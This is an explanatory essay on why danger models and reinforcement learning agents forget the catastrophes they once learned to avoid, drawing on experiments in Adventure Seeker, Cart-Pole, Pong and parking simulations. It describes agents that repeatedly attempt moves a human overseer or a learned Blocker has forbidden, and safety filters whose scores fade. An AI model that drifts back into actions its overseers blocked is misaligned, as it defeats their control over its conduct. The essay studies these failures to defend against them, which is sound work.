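# How continually retrained danger models forget the catastrophes an agent has learned to avoid

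## Learned danger models and catastrophic forgetting

A danger model is a learned model that scores how dangerous a situation or an action is. Designers attach one to a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error, to help the agent avoid accidents. A driving agent in a simulator, for example, crashes often early in training, and each crash supplies examples of the last seconds before a collision. After a few million steps, the agent drives well and its recent logs contain no crashes, so a danger model that keeps training on those logs learns only from safe driving. It may then give lower danger scores to the situations that used to end in collisions, and if the scores drop far enough, the agent can start to crash again.

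Accidents are scarce in driving data. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the safety problems of self-driving cars to the rarity of safety-critical events combined with the enormous variety of driving situations, and notes the same difficulty in medical diagnosis and aerospace. In the simulator, the agent's success at avoiding accidents adds to this natural rarity.

### How an agent learns what to do

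At each step the agent observes a state (for the car, its position, its speed and the traffic around it), takes an action (steer, brake, accelerate) and receives a reward, a number measuring how well that step went. Its rule for choosing actions is called its policy, and is usually a neural network. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the aim as finding a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards over time, so a good policy will choose an action with a low immediate reward if it leads to high enough rewards later.

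Many methods get there by estimating values. Q-learning, the method behind much of the evidence on this subject, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. After each step the estimate moves towards the reward just received plus the value of the best action in the next state, s′:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η × ( r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

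Here r is the reward, η is a step size, and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The policy follows directly from the estimates. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except for an occasional random action to explore.

Murphy gives the example of a corridor of three squares, where stepping off the lower end earns a reward of 1 and every other move earns 0. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9 and η is 1. In the first episode the agent wanders until it steps off the end, so the estimate for "down" on the third square becomes 1. The effect of the reward then moves back one square per episode, so the estimate for "down" becomes 0.9 on the second square in the second episode and 0.81 on the first square in the third.

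Negative rewards spread to earlier squares less readily than positive ones. Suppose Murphy's corridor had a cliff at its upper end, with a reward of −1 for stepping over it. When the agent first does so, the estimate for "up" on the first square drops to −1, but the penalty spreads no further. The update uses the *best* action in the next state, and on the first square that is still to walk down, worth 0.81. So "up" on the second square gets a value of about 0.73, as if there were no cliff. This is correct, since a sensible agent on the first square would turn round. But it means that everything the agent has learned about the cliff is stored in one estimate, the value of "up" on the first square.

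### Fresh data and stored data

Fresh data is experience collected by the current policy or a very recent one. Some algorithms learn their policy only from fresh data and discard that data after use. Q-learning can also learn from steps that older versions of the policy took, or even from a different system's logs. Engineers therefore usually give it a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which training draws random batches. According to Murphy, the buffer lets training use each step many times, and it makes learning more stable because the examples in a batch no longer all come from adjacent moments.

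However, buffers are usually finite, so new experience pushes out the oldest. A buffer that holds the last million steps contains no crashes if the agent has driven safely for the last two million. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) warn in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* that large negative rewards do not help an agent in this position, because the penalties leave the buffer along with the crashes.

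### Catastrophes, danger states and danger models

In this literature, a catastrophe is an outcome that the designer or overseer says must not happen. Someone has to specify these outcomes because, to the learning algorithm, a crash differs from a late arrival only in the size of the reward. Lipton and colleagues use the term "avoidable catastrophes" for states that, based on prior knowledge, an optimal policy should visit rarely or never. Their method requires the designer only to recognise a catastrophe after it happens.

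A danger state is a state from which the agent can reach a catastrophe within a few steps. Formally, its distance to some catastrophe, measured as the length of the shortest sequence of transitions between them, is less than a chosen radius. The concept is useful in physical environments because they change gradually. A parked car, for example, is not under water one second later. If any state could follow any other, every state would be a danger state.

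Lipton and colleagues also assume that an optimal policy rarely enters danger states. This assumption is stronger than it looks, because a careful driver on a two-lane road spends much of the trip one turn of the wheel and two seconds away from a head-on collision. Defining danger by the shortest path to a catastrophe ignores how likely the agent is to take that path. In practice, a learned danger model partly avoids this problem because its labels come from what actually happened.

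In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train a danger model, which they call a safety critic, for a simulated four-legged robot. They label each state in the robot's recorded runs 1 if no failure follows within the next H steps and 0 if one does. A network then learns to predict the probability of staying safe over that horizon. Unsafe states shortly before a failure carry more weight in training than earlier ones, because the earlier states are weaker evidence of danger.

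Other danger models are called fear models, learned cost models, or Blockers, which are classifiers that imitate a human overseer's decisions to block an agent's actions. Some score only a state, while others score a state together with a proposed action. The most important error for safety is the false negative, in which the model scores a dangerous state or action as safe.

### What designers do with a danger score

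The simplest way to use a danger model's prediction is as a penalty. The intrinsic-fear algorithm of Lipton and colleagues multiplies the predicted probability of catastrophe by a fixed weight and subtracts the result from the target of the Q-learning update. With a weight of 10, a predicted 30% chance of catastrophe in a state lowers the target by 3 units of reward. The agent can still enter that state if doing so leads to enough reward later.

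A designer who dislikes that kind of trade can keep danger out of the reward and set a limit on expected cost. The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises expected reward while keeping the expected discounted sum of its costs, written V^C, at or below a limit d. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) uses this formulation for a simulated running robot that incurs a cost of 1 on every step on which it exceeds 3.2096 metres per second. A simple formula supplies the cost here, but nobody has one for "about to hit a cyclist", so a driving agent would have to use a network that learns to estimate it, and that network is a danger model. The limit applies on average, so single violations can still occur.

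The third use is a filter between the policy and the world. The policy proposes an action, the danger model scores it, and the filter lets it through, blocks it or alters it. The filter of Ju and colleagues makes the smallest change that stops the safety score from falling too fast. If h is the critic's current score, m a safety margin and c a small constant, then the score after the next step must satisfy

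h(next) ≥ h(now) − c × ( h(now) − m )

If the score is 2, the margin is 1 and c is 0.1, the next score must be at least 1.9. The closer the robot gets to the margin, the more slowly it may approach.

A danger model whose scores fade would undermine all of these arrangements. With a penalty, the penalty shrinks, and the reward that first drew the agent towards the danger draws it there again. With a constraint, the model's estimate falls below the limit, and the constraint stops restricting the agent. The failure may be most abrupt with a filter, because a policy that has always had one may never have learned to avoid the danger itself. Ju and colleagues train their policy to need fewer corrections, which should reduce this problem.

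### Why neural networks forget

A model can lose what it learned about crashes merely because it trains on something else. McCloskey and Cohen described this kind of forgetting in 1989, well before modern reinforcement learning, and *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts their experiment with simple addition. They trained a small network on the 17 "ones" facts (1 + 1 up to 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 up to 1 + 9) until it had learned them thoroughly, then trained it on the 17 "twos" facts alone. Within one to five rounds, correct answers on the ones had fallen from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later the figure was 1%, and by round 15 the network got none of them right. In comparable experiments with word pairs, people forget gradually.

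Researchers call this catastrophic interference or catastrophic forgetting. "Catastrophic" describes the loss, whether or not the lost material concerned anything dangerous.

Networks forget because the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, contribute to many answers. This sharing lets a network respond sensibly to inputs it wasn't trained on, but it also means that new training can change old answers. French describes learning as movement through the space of all possible weight settings. Training on the first set of facts brings the network to a point that suits those facts. Training on the second set moves it to a point that suits the second set, and nothing in the procedure checks whether the new point still suits the first.

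A toy model shows how training only on safe examples can weaken what a danger model has learned. Its only input is closeness to the car ahead, from 0 (clear road) to 1 (at the bumper), and its score is σ(8 × closeness − 4), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The score is 0.02 on a clear road and 0.98 at the bumper. If the model is then trained only on clear roads, all labeled "safe", each example lowers the constant term, −4, a little but leaves the 8 unchanged, because closeness is 0. The constant also affects the score at the bumper, so by the time it reaches −8, that score has dropped from 0.98 to 0.5.

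The model forgets much faster when the safe examples resemble the danger. At a step size of 0.1, the drop takes about 29,000 clear-road examples, because the updates shrink as the safe score approaches zero. If the safe examples instead show moderate traffic, at a closeness of 0.3, about 1,300 are enough. This agrees with French's diagnosis that forgetting comes largely from overlap between the network's internal representations of old and new material.

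Slower training alone does not prevent forgetting. French (1997) argues in *Pseudo-recurrent connectionist networks* that even when new material arrives gradually, radical forgetting can follow unless old material is mixed in. Unlike a person, a standard network that has learned about penguins may need to see them again while learning about tractors to avoid forgetting them.

The 1999 review adds two qualifications. First, a network that fails every test on the old material may still relearn it very quickly when the examples return. This is less reassuring for a danger model than for an arithmetic network, because the returning examples may be crashes. Second, a network already trained on a broad sample of a highly regular domain can show little or no catastrophic interference later. The addition result is therefore a poor guide to how badly any particular modern danger model will forget.

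### Why a lookup table does not

A lookup table stores a separate number for every state and action, so updating one entry leaves the others unchanged. In the corridor with the cliff, the −1 for stepping over the edge stays at −1 however many episodes the agent spends walking the other way. Lipton and colleagues point out that, more generally, an agent using a table never forgets what it has learned about how its environment behaves, even as its policy changes.

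Lookup tables do not scale or generalise. Ten sensor readings with a hundred levels each give 10^20 possible states, and an entry for a crash at 61 kilometres an hour does not affect the entry for 62. French puts lookup tables, which are perfectly stable but cannot generalise, at the opposite end of a scale from neural networks, which generalise but are unstable. Driving requires generalisation, so it needs networks or something like them, which are prone to forgetting.

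### What exactly has forgotten

In an agent with a danger model, at least three components can forget. The value estimate forgets when the predicted return for accelerating towards a stationary lorry gradually rises again. The policy can also forget if it is a separate network. In plain Q-learning, the policy picks the action with the highest estimated value, so it changes with the value estimate. The danger model forgets when its score for approaching the lorry drops.

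A crash count shows that the agent is crashing again, but not which part failed. The danger model might still score the situation at 0.98 while the penalty is too small to outweigh the reward. Or the value estimate might be intact for most situations while the danger model no longer flags one of them.

Formal definitions of forgetting mostly concern the agent. Coursey and colleagues study robots that lose a leg and later get it back. They require the current policy's expected reward on every earlier task to stay within a tolerance ε of that achieved by the best policy learned on that task. They separately require costs on earlier tasks to stay within their limits. Both are conditions on the policy's behaviour, so a danger model could decay for a long time before the policy violated either one. Their tasks also change because of events outside the agent's control, whereas the driving agent's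 roads stayed the same and only its own behaviour changed the data.

Ju and colleagues address the danger model directly. They write that as the policy improves and unsafe events become rare, a safety critic can overfit to the current stage of training and forget earlier failure modes. They give this as their reason for keeping a separate store of unsafe examples, but a reason for a design is weaker evidence than a measurement. Forgetting could be measured by keeping a fixed collection of old danger states out of training and recording at regular intervals how many of them the danger model scores as safe.

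## How avoiding a danger removes it from the training data

A driving agent influences its own data, because each action helps determine which situation comes next. Most machine learning models have no such influence. For example, a network that sorts photographs of cats does not change how many cats people photograph.

Lipton and colleagues describe the consequence as a three-step loop. Training on a distribution of experience D, which includes many crashes, produces a safe policy. That policy generates a new distribution, D′, with few or no crashes. Training on D′ produces a policy that crashes again.

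The agent in their loop has no danger model, so the forgetting happens in the network that estimates Q. The same steps apply to a danger model trained on D′ if the policy depends on that model's scores.

### Conditions for the loop

Forgetting requires training to continue after the policy has become safe. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes agents that learned Atari games while a person blocked their worst moves. In Pong, the agent's attempts at forbidden moves became rarer only when the learning rate was zero, which freezes the weights. That is reasonable for an agent with nothing left to learn, but designers who keep training a self-driving car usually want it to improve.

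The network must also use some of the same weights for safe and dangerous situations, which a lookup table does not do, and something must draw the agent back towards the danger. Lipton and colleagues imagine a robot barber that gets more reward for a closer shave. The reward rises until the blade cuts the customer, so a robot that has forgotten about cuts will move the blade towards that point.

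The agent may not need such a strong incentive to return to the danger. According to *Trial without Error*, Pong itself gives the agent no incentive to stay out of the forbidden zone, so nothing keeps it out once the learned penalty fades.

Some colleagues of Lipton's team suspected that the problem arose instead because Q-learning trains on data from policies other than the one it is learning about. So the team also tested expected SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that estimates the value of the policy the agent is following, in two toy environments. It did not solve the problem. *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018) reports a similar pattern in an agent that learns a policy function alongside its value function. The agent still crashed periodically after hundreds of millions of training steps, and the paper tentatively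 attributes this to the growing rarity of crashes.

### Why the catastrophes are periodic

When the agent relapses, the new crashes enter the replay buffer. The value estimates for the moments before them drop, and the danger model again has dangerous examples to learn from. The policy then becomes safe and the crashes stop, so no newer crashes replace these examples as they age.

If agents forgot only because crashes aged out of a million-step buffer, each burst of crashes would protect the agent for at least a million steps. The intervals between bursts need not be regular, though. Lipton and colleagues saw agents swing between a sensible policy and a reckless one, but the pace of the swings evened out, and every run soon reached a constant rate of catastrophes that further training did not reduce. An agent can therefore crash at a constant rate while repeatedly learning and forgetting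 the same lesson.

Three things can weaken a danger model during the safe part of this cycle. The buffer can discard the old danger examples, the falling base rate can lower every score, and training on safe examples can overwrite what the network learned from dangerous ones.

### Eviction from the replay buffer

A standard replay buffer discards its oldest data first, so its size determines how long a crash stays in it. *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay* (2017) lists several well-known systems whose buffers hold a million steps, and criticizes researchers for not tuning that number.

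In *Trial without Error*, one step in 166 was dangerous while the Pong agent was still learning. At that rate, a full buffer would hold about 6,000 danger examples, and a random batch of 32 steps would have an 18% chance of including at least one. After the agent had learned, the rate was roughly one in 100,000. A full buffer would then hold about 10 danger examples, and a batch would have only a 0.03% chance of including any.

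The 10 examples may also have little variety. If the designer counts the last five states before each crash as dangerous, the examples come from only two crashes. Both might be rear-end collisions, in which case the buffer would contain no examples of crashes with cyclists.

A bigger buffer would keep old crashes in the training data for longer, but *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) found that agents generally perform better when they train on data from recent policies. With a buffer of 10 million steps, cutting the age of the oldest policy to a tenth improved performance on most of the Atari games. The exceptions were games with sparse rewards, such as Private Eye. Crashes are also sparse in a good driver's logs, so the usual advice to discard old data may work worst for them.

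If the agent keeps its entire history, no danger examples are evicted, but they become a smaller share of the data as the history grows. Suppose one step in 166 is a danger example for the first 200,000 steps, about as long as the Pong agent took to learn, and one in 100,000 after that. The first 200,000 steps contribute about 1,200 danger examples. After 10 million steps, one stored step in 7,700 is a danger example, and after 100 million, one in 45,000 is. Lipton and colleagues argue more generally that states a policy never meets will eventually make up a vanishingly small part of the training data, even if training samples evenly from the agent's entire history.

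Prioritised replay draws steps with large prediction errors more often, but *Event Tables for Efficient Experience Replay* (2022) suggests that the value network can still overfit to the routes that the current policy takes. This is a hypothesis about a small obstacle course, though the paper predicts that the problem will matter more in large environments such as the racing game Gran Turismo, where an agent can forget what happens when it leaves the track. A separate danger buffer, such as the one Ju and colleagues use, keeps safe and dangerous steps from competing for space.

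### Base-rate change

Even a danger model that forgets nothing should lower its scores when danger becomes rarer. To see why, let x be what the model observes about a state, and let y be 1 if the state is dangerous and 0 if it is safe. Bayes' theorem gives the odds of danger:

P(y=1 | x) / P(y=0 | x) = [ P(x | y=1) / P(x | y=0) ] × [ P(y=1) / P(y=0) ]

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

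log-odds of danger = log likelihood ratio + log prior odds

The likelihood ratio measures how much more often an observation like x occurs among dangerous states than among safe ones. The prior odds depend only on the base rate. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) uses this separation to adjust medical scores for populations in which a disease is more or less common. The likelihood ratio carries over between populations as long as sick patients look the same in both and healthy patients do too.

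A state with a score of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1. At a base rate of one in 166, the prior odds are 1 to 165, so the likelihood ratio must be 9 × 165 = 1,485. If the base rate falls to one in 100,000, the odds become 1,485 / 99,999, or about 0.015, and the score is also about 0.015. This fall in the base rate subtracts 6.4 from the log-odds of every state.

The new score is correct for the new data, because only about 1.5% of the states that look like this one are now dangerous. But a filter that blocks anything above 0.5 will let this state through. The filter would still block only states that used to score above 0.998. A penalty with a weight of 10 also shrinks, from 9 units of reward to 0.15.

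A designer who knows both base rates can compensate. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes that correcting a two-class model's log-odds for a change in base rate is equivalent to moving its threshold. Here, the threshold would have to move from 0.5 to about 0.0016. If danger disappears from the data, the prior odds of danger are zero and no finite correction exists.

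The calibrated score is also valid only for the policy that produced the data. If the car starts driving closer to lorries again, the base rate may return to one in 166, and the score of 0.015 would then be about sixty times too low. A designer wants the danger model precisely for when the policy begins to do something it has lately avoided.

### Interference

A falling base rate lowers the predicted log-odds of danger equally in every state, while the effect of interference depends on how much a state has in common with the safe training examples.

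A linear classifier shows the mechanism. It gives a state with features x the score σ(w·x), where w is its vector of weights and w·x, called the logit, is the log-odds of danger. For a safe state x_s with predicted danger p_s, the standard loss is −log(1 − p_s), and its gradient with respect to the weights is p_s × x_s. One update with learning rate η therefore changes the weights by −η × p_s × x_s. The logit of a danger state x_d changes with them, by

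−η × p_s × (x_s·x_d)

The dot product x_s·x_d measures the overlap between the two states. Suppose that x_s has length 1, the overlap is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1. The safe state starts with a logit of −2 (a score of 0.12), and the danger state with a logit of +1 (a score of 0.73). The first update lowers the danger logit by 0.1 × 0.12 × 0.5, or 0.006. The safe logit falls twice as fast, so when it reaches −4, after about 490 updates, the danger logit has fallen to 0 and the danger score to 0.5.

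The decline then slows, and the danger logit takes another 3,500 updates to fall by one more unit. The danger score reaches one half after about 160 updates at an overlap of 0.9 and after about 4,000 at an overlap of 0.25, and it never falls when there is no overlap.

Zero overlap is hard to achieve because most classifiers have a constant term, which works like a feature with the value 1 in every state and so adds 1 to every dot product. Gradient descent also adjusts to a lower base rate by lowering this constant, so interference and base-rate change partly share a mechanism, although they are separate in theory.

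If x_d also has length 1, one danger example in the training data initially raises the danger logit by 0.027, enough to cancel four or five safe updates. At a rate of one in 166, about three danger examples would appear during those 490 updates, too few to prevent the decline. At one in 100,000, there would almost certainly be none.

The same reasoning applies to any model that learns by gradient descent. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) derives how a small update on example B changes the loss on example A. To a first approximation, the change is minus the learning rate times the dot product of the two loss gradients. If the gradients point in opposing directions, learning B increases the loss on A.

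Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, gives an exact formula for the total damage after any number of updates, for models trained with squared error in which only the last layer learns. If A is the old task and Δ is the overall change in the weights since the model mastered it, the loss on A rises by

½ × Δᵀ Σ_A Δ

where Σ_A records which feature directions the old task uses, and how strongly. For an old task with only one danger state, this is half the squared change in that state's score. Weight changes in directions that the old task does not use cost nothing. But if the old and new tasks share a direction and their best weights disagree along it, the model cannot reach the best weights for the new task without some loss on the old one.

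In the numerical example, the loss was avoidable. Moving the weights against x_s − 0.5·x_d, instead of against x_s, would have lowered the safe logit and left the danger logit unchanged. Ordinary training does not move the weights in this direction, because a batch of safe examples contains no information about x_d.

In a full network, the features also change during training. *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (2026) replaces the features with the gradients of the network's outputs with respect to all its weights, and uses the overlap of these gradients to predict, before any new training, how the outputs on old data will shift. It computes the gradients at the start of the new training, so the approximation should be best for short runs, but a danger model may train for millions of steps.

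### Telling base-rate change from interference

A new threshold can fix forgetting caused by a change in the base rate, but not forgetting caused by interference. The fixed collection of old danger states used to reveal forgetting can also help identify the cause, if the designer records the log-odds of each state. If only the base rate has changed, all the log-odds drop by about the same amount and keep their order. If there is interference, danger states that resemble everyday driving drop furthest, and some may end up below safe states, in which case no single threshold can separate the two groups.

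A second check tests whether the order of the data matters. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) shows that learning by gradient descent forgets, whereas exact Bayesian updating does not. One symptom is that the result of gradient descent depends on the order of the examples even when the order carries no information. A designer could therefore train one copy of the danger model on the agent's records in their original order and another on the same records shuffled, using the same base rate for both. If the first copy gives much weaker warnings about old crashes than the second, the order of training is responsible.

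### When a warning prevents the accident

Many danger models label a state by what happened next, so a dangerous state can be labelled safe if a warning prevents the accident. Suppose the model gives an approach to a stationary lorry a danger score of 0.9, and a filter applies the brakes. No crash follows, so the approach is recorded as safe.

Medicine has the same problem. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond to a high score by giving fluids and hydrocortisone, which keep the patient's blood pressure from dropping. In the records, the model then seems to have overestimated the risk, and it looks less accurate the more effective the treatment is.

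Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, work out what happens if analysts repeatedly replace such a model with one fitted only to the latest data. For a given patient, each new score is a function h of the previous one:

new score = h(old score)

A higher score leads to a stronger intervention, which lowers the observed risk. So h slopes downwards and has exactly one fixed point, where the old and new scores agree. If the slope there is −1 or steeper, the scores end up alternating between two values unless they start at the fixed point. If interventions respond gently enough to the scores, the scores settle at a value that already includes the effect of the intervention.

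If the risk is 0.8 without intervention, and an intervention removes a share of the risk equal to the score, successive scores are 0.8, 0.16, 0.67 and 0.26, and they gradually settle at 0.44. If staff instead do nothing below a score of 0.5 and cut the risk to 0.1 above it, the scores alternate between 0.8 and 0.1. The theorem assumes a smooth response, but this threshold response is close to a very steep smooth one. Whenever the score is 0.1, nobody intervenes and the true risk is 0.8.

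Every score in this calculation fits its data perfectly, so periodic failure can occur without any forgetting in the network. A filter with a hard threshold resembles the steep case, while a penalty is probably closer to the gentle one. Blockers are less prone to this problem because their labels record whether a person judged an action unacceptable, regardless of what happened afterwards.

### Cumulative and finite memory

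Liley and colleagues assume that analysts ignore all earlier data. How much it would help to keep that data is the subject of a formal comparison by Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*. Their agent chooses between completing a task and obeying a rule. It first meets a situation n_H times in an environment that rewards obedience, then n times in one that rewards only the task. With cumulative memory, it counts every exposure, and its probability of breaking the rule is

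(α + n) / (α + β + n_H + n)

where α and β describe its initial inclination. If they are equal, the probability reaches one half after exactly n_H contrary exposures, so 100 lessons take 100 contrary ones to reverse. With finite memory, the agent instead moves its probability a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest observation. At a fraction of one tenth, 7 contrary exposures are enough, however many lessons came before.

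Cumulative memory does less to delay the first violation. With α and β both equal to 1, after 100 lessons it takes 12 contrary exposures for a violation to become more likely than not, and after 1,000 lessons it takes 37. With finite memory, it takes at most 5.

The comparison also applies to prevented accidents. After 100 crashes in a situation, a danger score based on a count of all outcomes would fall to one half after about 100 prevented crashes in that situation, while a score with finite memory would fall that far after 7. The comparison does not apply to situations the agent has stopped visiting, because the formal learner keeps a separate record for each situation, as a lookup table does, and without new exposures the score stays the same under either kind of memory.

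Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks, which do share weights, to predict which action the environment would reward. After about 139 lessons per situation and then 21 contrary exposures per situation, a network that replayed its whole history broke the rule 12% of the time. Networks that trained only on the newest observation broke it more than 97% of the time after 3.5 contrary exposures per situation. This is good evidence that replay helps, but a danger model faces harder conditions. In the experiment, the old lessons still made up most of the replayed history, and the second environment kept presenting every situation. A car that drives safely for years would keep adding safe data and might never return to the situations in which it used to crash.

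Long memory also makes outdated lessons slow to correct. Brennan and colleagues reversed the order, giving the networks about 14 exposures per situation to the task-only environment first. After 139 corrective exposures per situation, the network with full replay still broke the rule about 10% of the time. Without replay, the rate fell below that level almost at once. A danger model that keeps training on every past crash could similarly go on flagging a junction long after engineers have rebuilt it.

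## Experiments on forgetting in agents and in danger models

Researchers have repeatedly measured forgetting in agents since 2016, but have seldom measured it in danger models. Much of the argument that danger models forget therefore relies on comparisons with other learned scorers, such as networks that distinguish real images from fake ones.

### Adventure Seeker and Cart-Pole

Lipton and colleagues first published their experiments in 2016. One of them used a game of their own, Adventure Seeker, in which a player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right. The player's position, s, is a number between 0 and 1, and each episode starts somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. At every step the player moves left or right by 0.01, and the game adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01:

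s′ = s ± 0.01 + noise

The reward for each step equals s, so the player gets more reward by standing higher. But if s rises above 1 or drops below 0, the player falls off the hill and the episode ends.

The only penalty for falling is losing the rewards that would have followed. Starting from 0.5, a player who always moves right collects about 37 units of reward before falling, after roughly 50 steps. A player who moves to 0.9 and stays near it has collected about as much by then, and keeps earning 0.9 per step. The best policy is therefore to move right below some threshold and left above it.

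The agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network that estimates the values. It quickly found a nearly optimal threshold policy, then alternated between that policy and one that moved right from every position, until the rate of falls levelled off. This happened both when the agent learned from each step as it occurred and when it used a replay buffer.

A later version of the paper attributes the collapse to the shape of the reward. Higher positions are worth more everywhere on the hill except in the last few hundredths before the edge. An agent that turns round at 0.9 stops collecting examples from that last stretch, and all its new examples fit the trend that higher is better. If the network extends this trend to the edge, it will send the player over it.

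The second test was Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in which a cart has to keep a pole balanced. The agent observes four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity) and pushes the cart left or right at each step. It receives a reward of 1 for every step on which the pole stays up and the cart stays on the screen. A perfect policy would never fail here either, but the DQN again settled at a constant rate of catastrophes. It typically caused 4,000 to 5,000, compared with a few hundred in the best runs with intrinsic fear.

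The constant rate is better evidence of forgetting than the total number of catastrophes. Early in training, every Cart-Pole episode lasted fewer than 20 steps, so an agent could cause 4,000 catastrophes within 80,000 steps, before it had learned to avoid them. A rate that stops falling shows that more experience no longer makes the agent safer, but forgetting may not be the cause, since an agent that had never quite mastered the task would also have a constant rate. Adventure Seeker is more convincing evidence of forgetting because the agent visibly had a good policy and lost it.

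### Switching off learning in Pong

*Trial without Error* tested the cause more directly in 2017. Its Pong agent used A3C, an algorithm that adjusts the policy itself instead of deriving it from Q-values. A3C trains on fresh data, without a replay buffer. The researchers declared the bottom of the screen a forbidden zone. For about four hours a person blocked every move into it, and then a Blocker took over. The agent received a penalty for each blocked attempt.

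In a comparison run, the agent still received penalties after the human stopped overseeing it, but nothing blocked its moves. It learned to avoid the zone most of the time, yet its catastrophe rate seemed to level off above zero. The agent had nothing to gain from entering the zone, because the penalty was larger than the most it could earn in a whole episode. The same flattening in Space Invaders is harder to interpret because the software cut every reward in that game to +1 or −1, so a penalty could not outweigh the points an agent might win afterwards.

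To find out why the Pong agent kept returning, the researchers went back to the blocked version and counted the agent's attempts to enter the zone. They set the learning rate to either the usual 0.0001 or zero, and they made the policy either stochastic, drawing each move at random according to the network's probabilities, or deterministic, always taking the most probable move.

| Policy | Learning | Attempted catastrophes per episode | Standard error |
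|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | On | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Deterministic | On | 0.079 | 0.017 |
| Stochastic | Off | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Deterministic | Off | 0 | 0 |

With learning on, the ordinary stochastic agent made about one attempt every 83 episodes. Freezing the network cut that rate to a quarter and cut the deterministic agent's rate to zero. The deterministic agent provides stronger evidence because its drop is about 4.6 times the standard error, compared with 2.2 times for the stochastic agent.

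After the agent had mastered Pong, the probability that the network assigned to a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and 0.3. One in a billion is low enough for practical purposes, but at 0.3 the agent will attempt a catastrophic action almost immediately.

The zero in the table is a little less impressive than it looks, because switching off learning preserves whatever policy the agent has at the time. If the researchers had frozen the network when the probability was 0.3, the agent would presumably have kept making the same mistake. A frozen deterministic agent may also encounter fewer kinds of situation than one whose policy keeps changing.

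All four figures describe the agent. The Blocker learned from the human's decisions and then stopped training, so it had no opportunity to forget.

### Rival explanations

Random moves explain only a small part of these results. They account for about a quarter of the ordinary Pong agent's attempts, judging by the 0.003 attempts that remained after learning stopped. Removing the randomness while learning continued made attempts more frequent. Perhaps once a forbidden move becomes a deterministic agent's first choice in some situation, the agent proposes it every time that situation arises, including just after the Blocker has refused it.

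Exploration is an equally poor explanation for the falls in Adventure Seeker. By a rough calculation, an agent that turned round at position 0.9 but took one action in ten at random would fall less than once in 100,000 steps. An agent that starts in the middle of the hill and always moves right falls after about 50 steps.

A more serious alternative explanation is that Q-learning is generally unstable. Lipton and colleagues cite work from the 1990s showing that Q-learning can oscillate or diverge when a network or similar approximation replaces the table. Their check with expected SARSA does not rule this out, since one of the reports they cite, by Geoffrey Gordon in 1996, describes "chattering" in a version of SARSA. The Pong result is better evidence against this explanation, because A3C is not a form of Q-learning.

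However, A3C and Q-learning share one source of instability, called bootstrapping, in which value estimates are trained partly on other value estimates. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (2025) lists bootstrapping, changes in the policy and the resulting shifts in the data among the reasons the learning problem keeps changing even within a single task. According to the paper, researchers still don't fully understand which properties of neural networks lead to forgetting.

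The policy might also drift for reasons largely unrelated to the rarity of catastrophes. *Forgetting is Everywhere* cites a 2022 finding by Schaul and colleagues that a value-based agent's preferred action changes in a large share of situations after just a few updates, an effect called policy churn. It also notes that networks can forget even when their training data's distribution stays the same. If so, a policy would sometimes choose forbidden moves however many crashes its data contained. Rarity would still matter, because it determines how long the agent waits for an example that corrects the drift.

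The Pong agent's training included another source of drift, an entropy bonus, which is a small reward for spreading probability over several moves. In situations the agent visits, the bonus tends to raise the probability of moves the agent has stopped using, including forbidden ones. But it has almost no effect on a move whose probability is one in a billion, so something else must start raising that probability.

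Setting the learning rate to zero removes all of these causes at once, so the test shows that continued updating causes most of the attempts, but not which change in the network produces them. A more specific test would leave learning on and keep a steady share of old penalties in the training data. If the attempts continued, a shortage of those examples could not be the cause.

Lipton and colleagues sampled catastrophic states more often than chance when training their DQNs, but the agents did no better. This is evidence that the rarity of those states wasn't the whole explanation in their two toy games, although it doesn't show what else was wrong.

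### Later evidence on agents

More recent experiments confirm that agents forget, usually when the experimenter changes the task. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), simulated cars spend 500,000 steps learning to park in perpendicular spaces and then switch to spaces angled at 25 degrees. After the switch, agents trained with PPO, an algorithm that learns from fresh data, lost their ability to park in perpendicular spaces, as did agents trained with another algorithm, Drama.

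Agents trained with SAC, which uses a replay buffer, kept the old skill as long as the buffer held enough examples of it. Once new data had pushed those examples out, they forgot it too. The same pattern appeared when the researchers reversed the order of the tasks. This is good evidence that eviction from a buffer causes forgetting. But the agents lost a skill rather than the avoidance of a danger, and the old data stopped because the experimenter cut it off, not because the agents had improved.

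*Retaining by Doing* (2025) compared reinforcement learning in language models with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce examples that someone else supplied. Across several tasks and model families, the models trained with reinforcement learning performed well on the new task and forgot substantially less. The paper attributes this mainly to training on fresh data generated by the model itself.

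That finding is compatible with the account in which fresh data causes forgetting. Training on a model's own outputs may disturb its other abilities less than training on outputs from another source. But a safe agent's fresh data contains no crashes, so it can't correct any drift that does occur. The Pong agent forgot even though it trained on fresh data.

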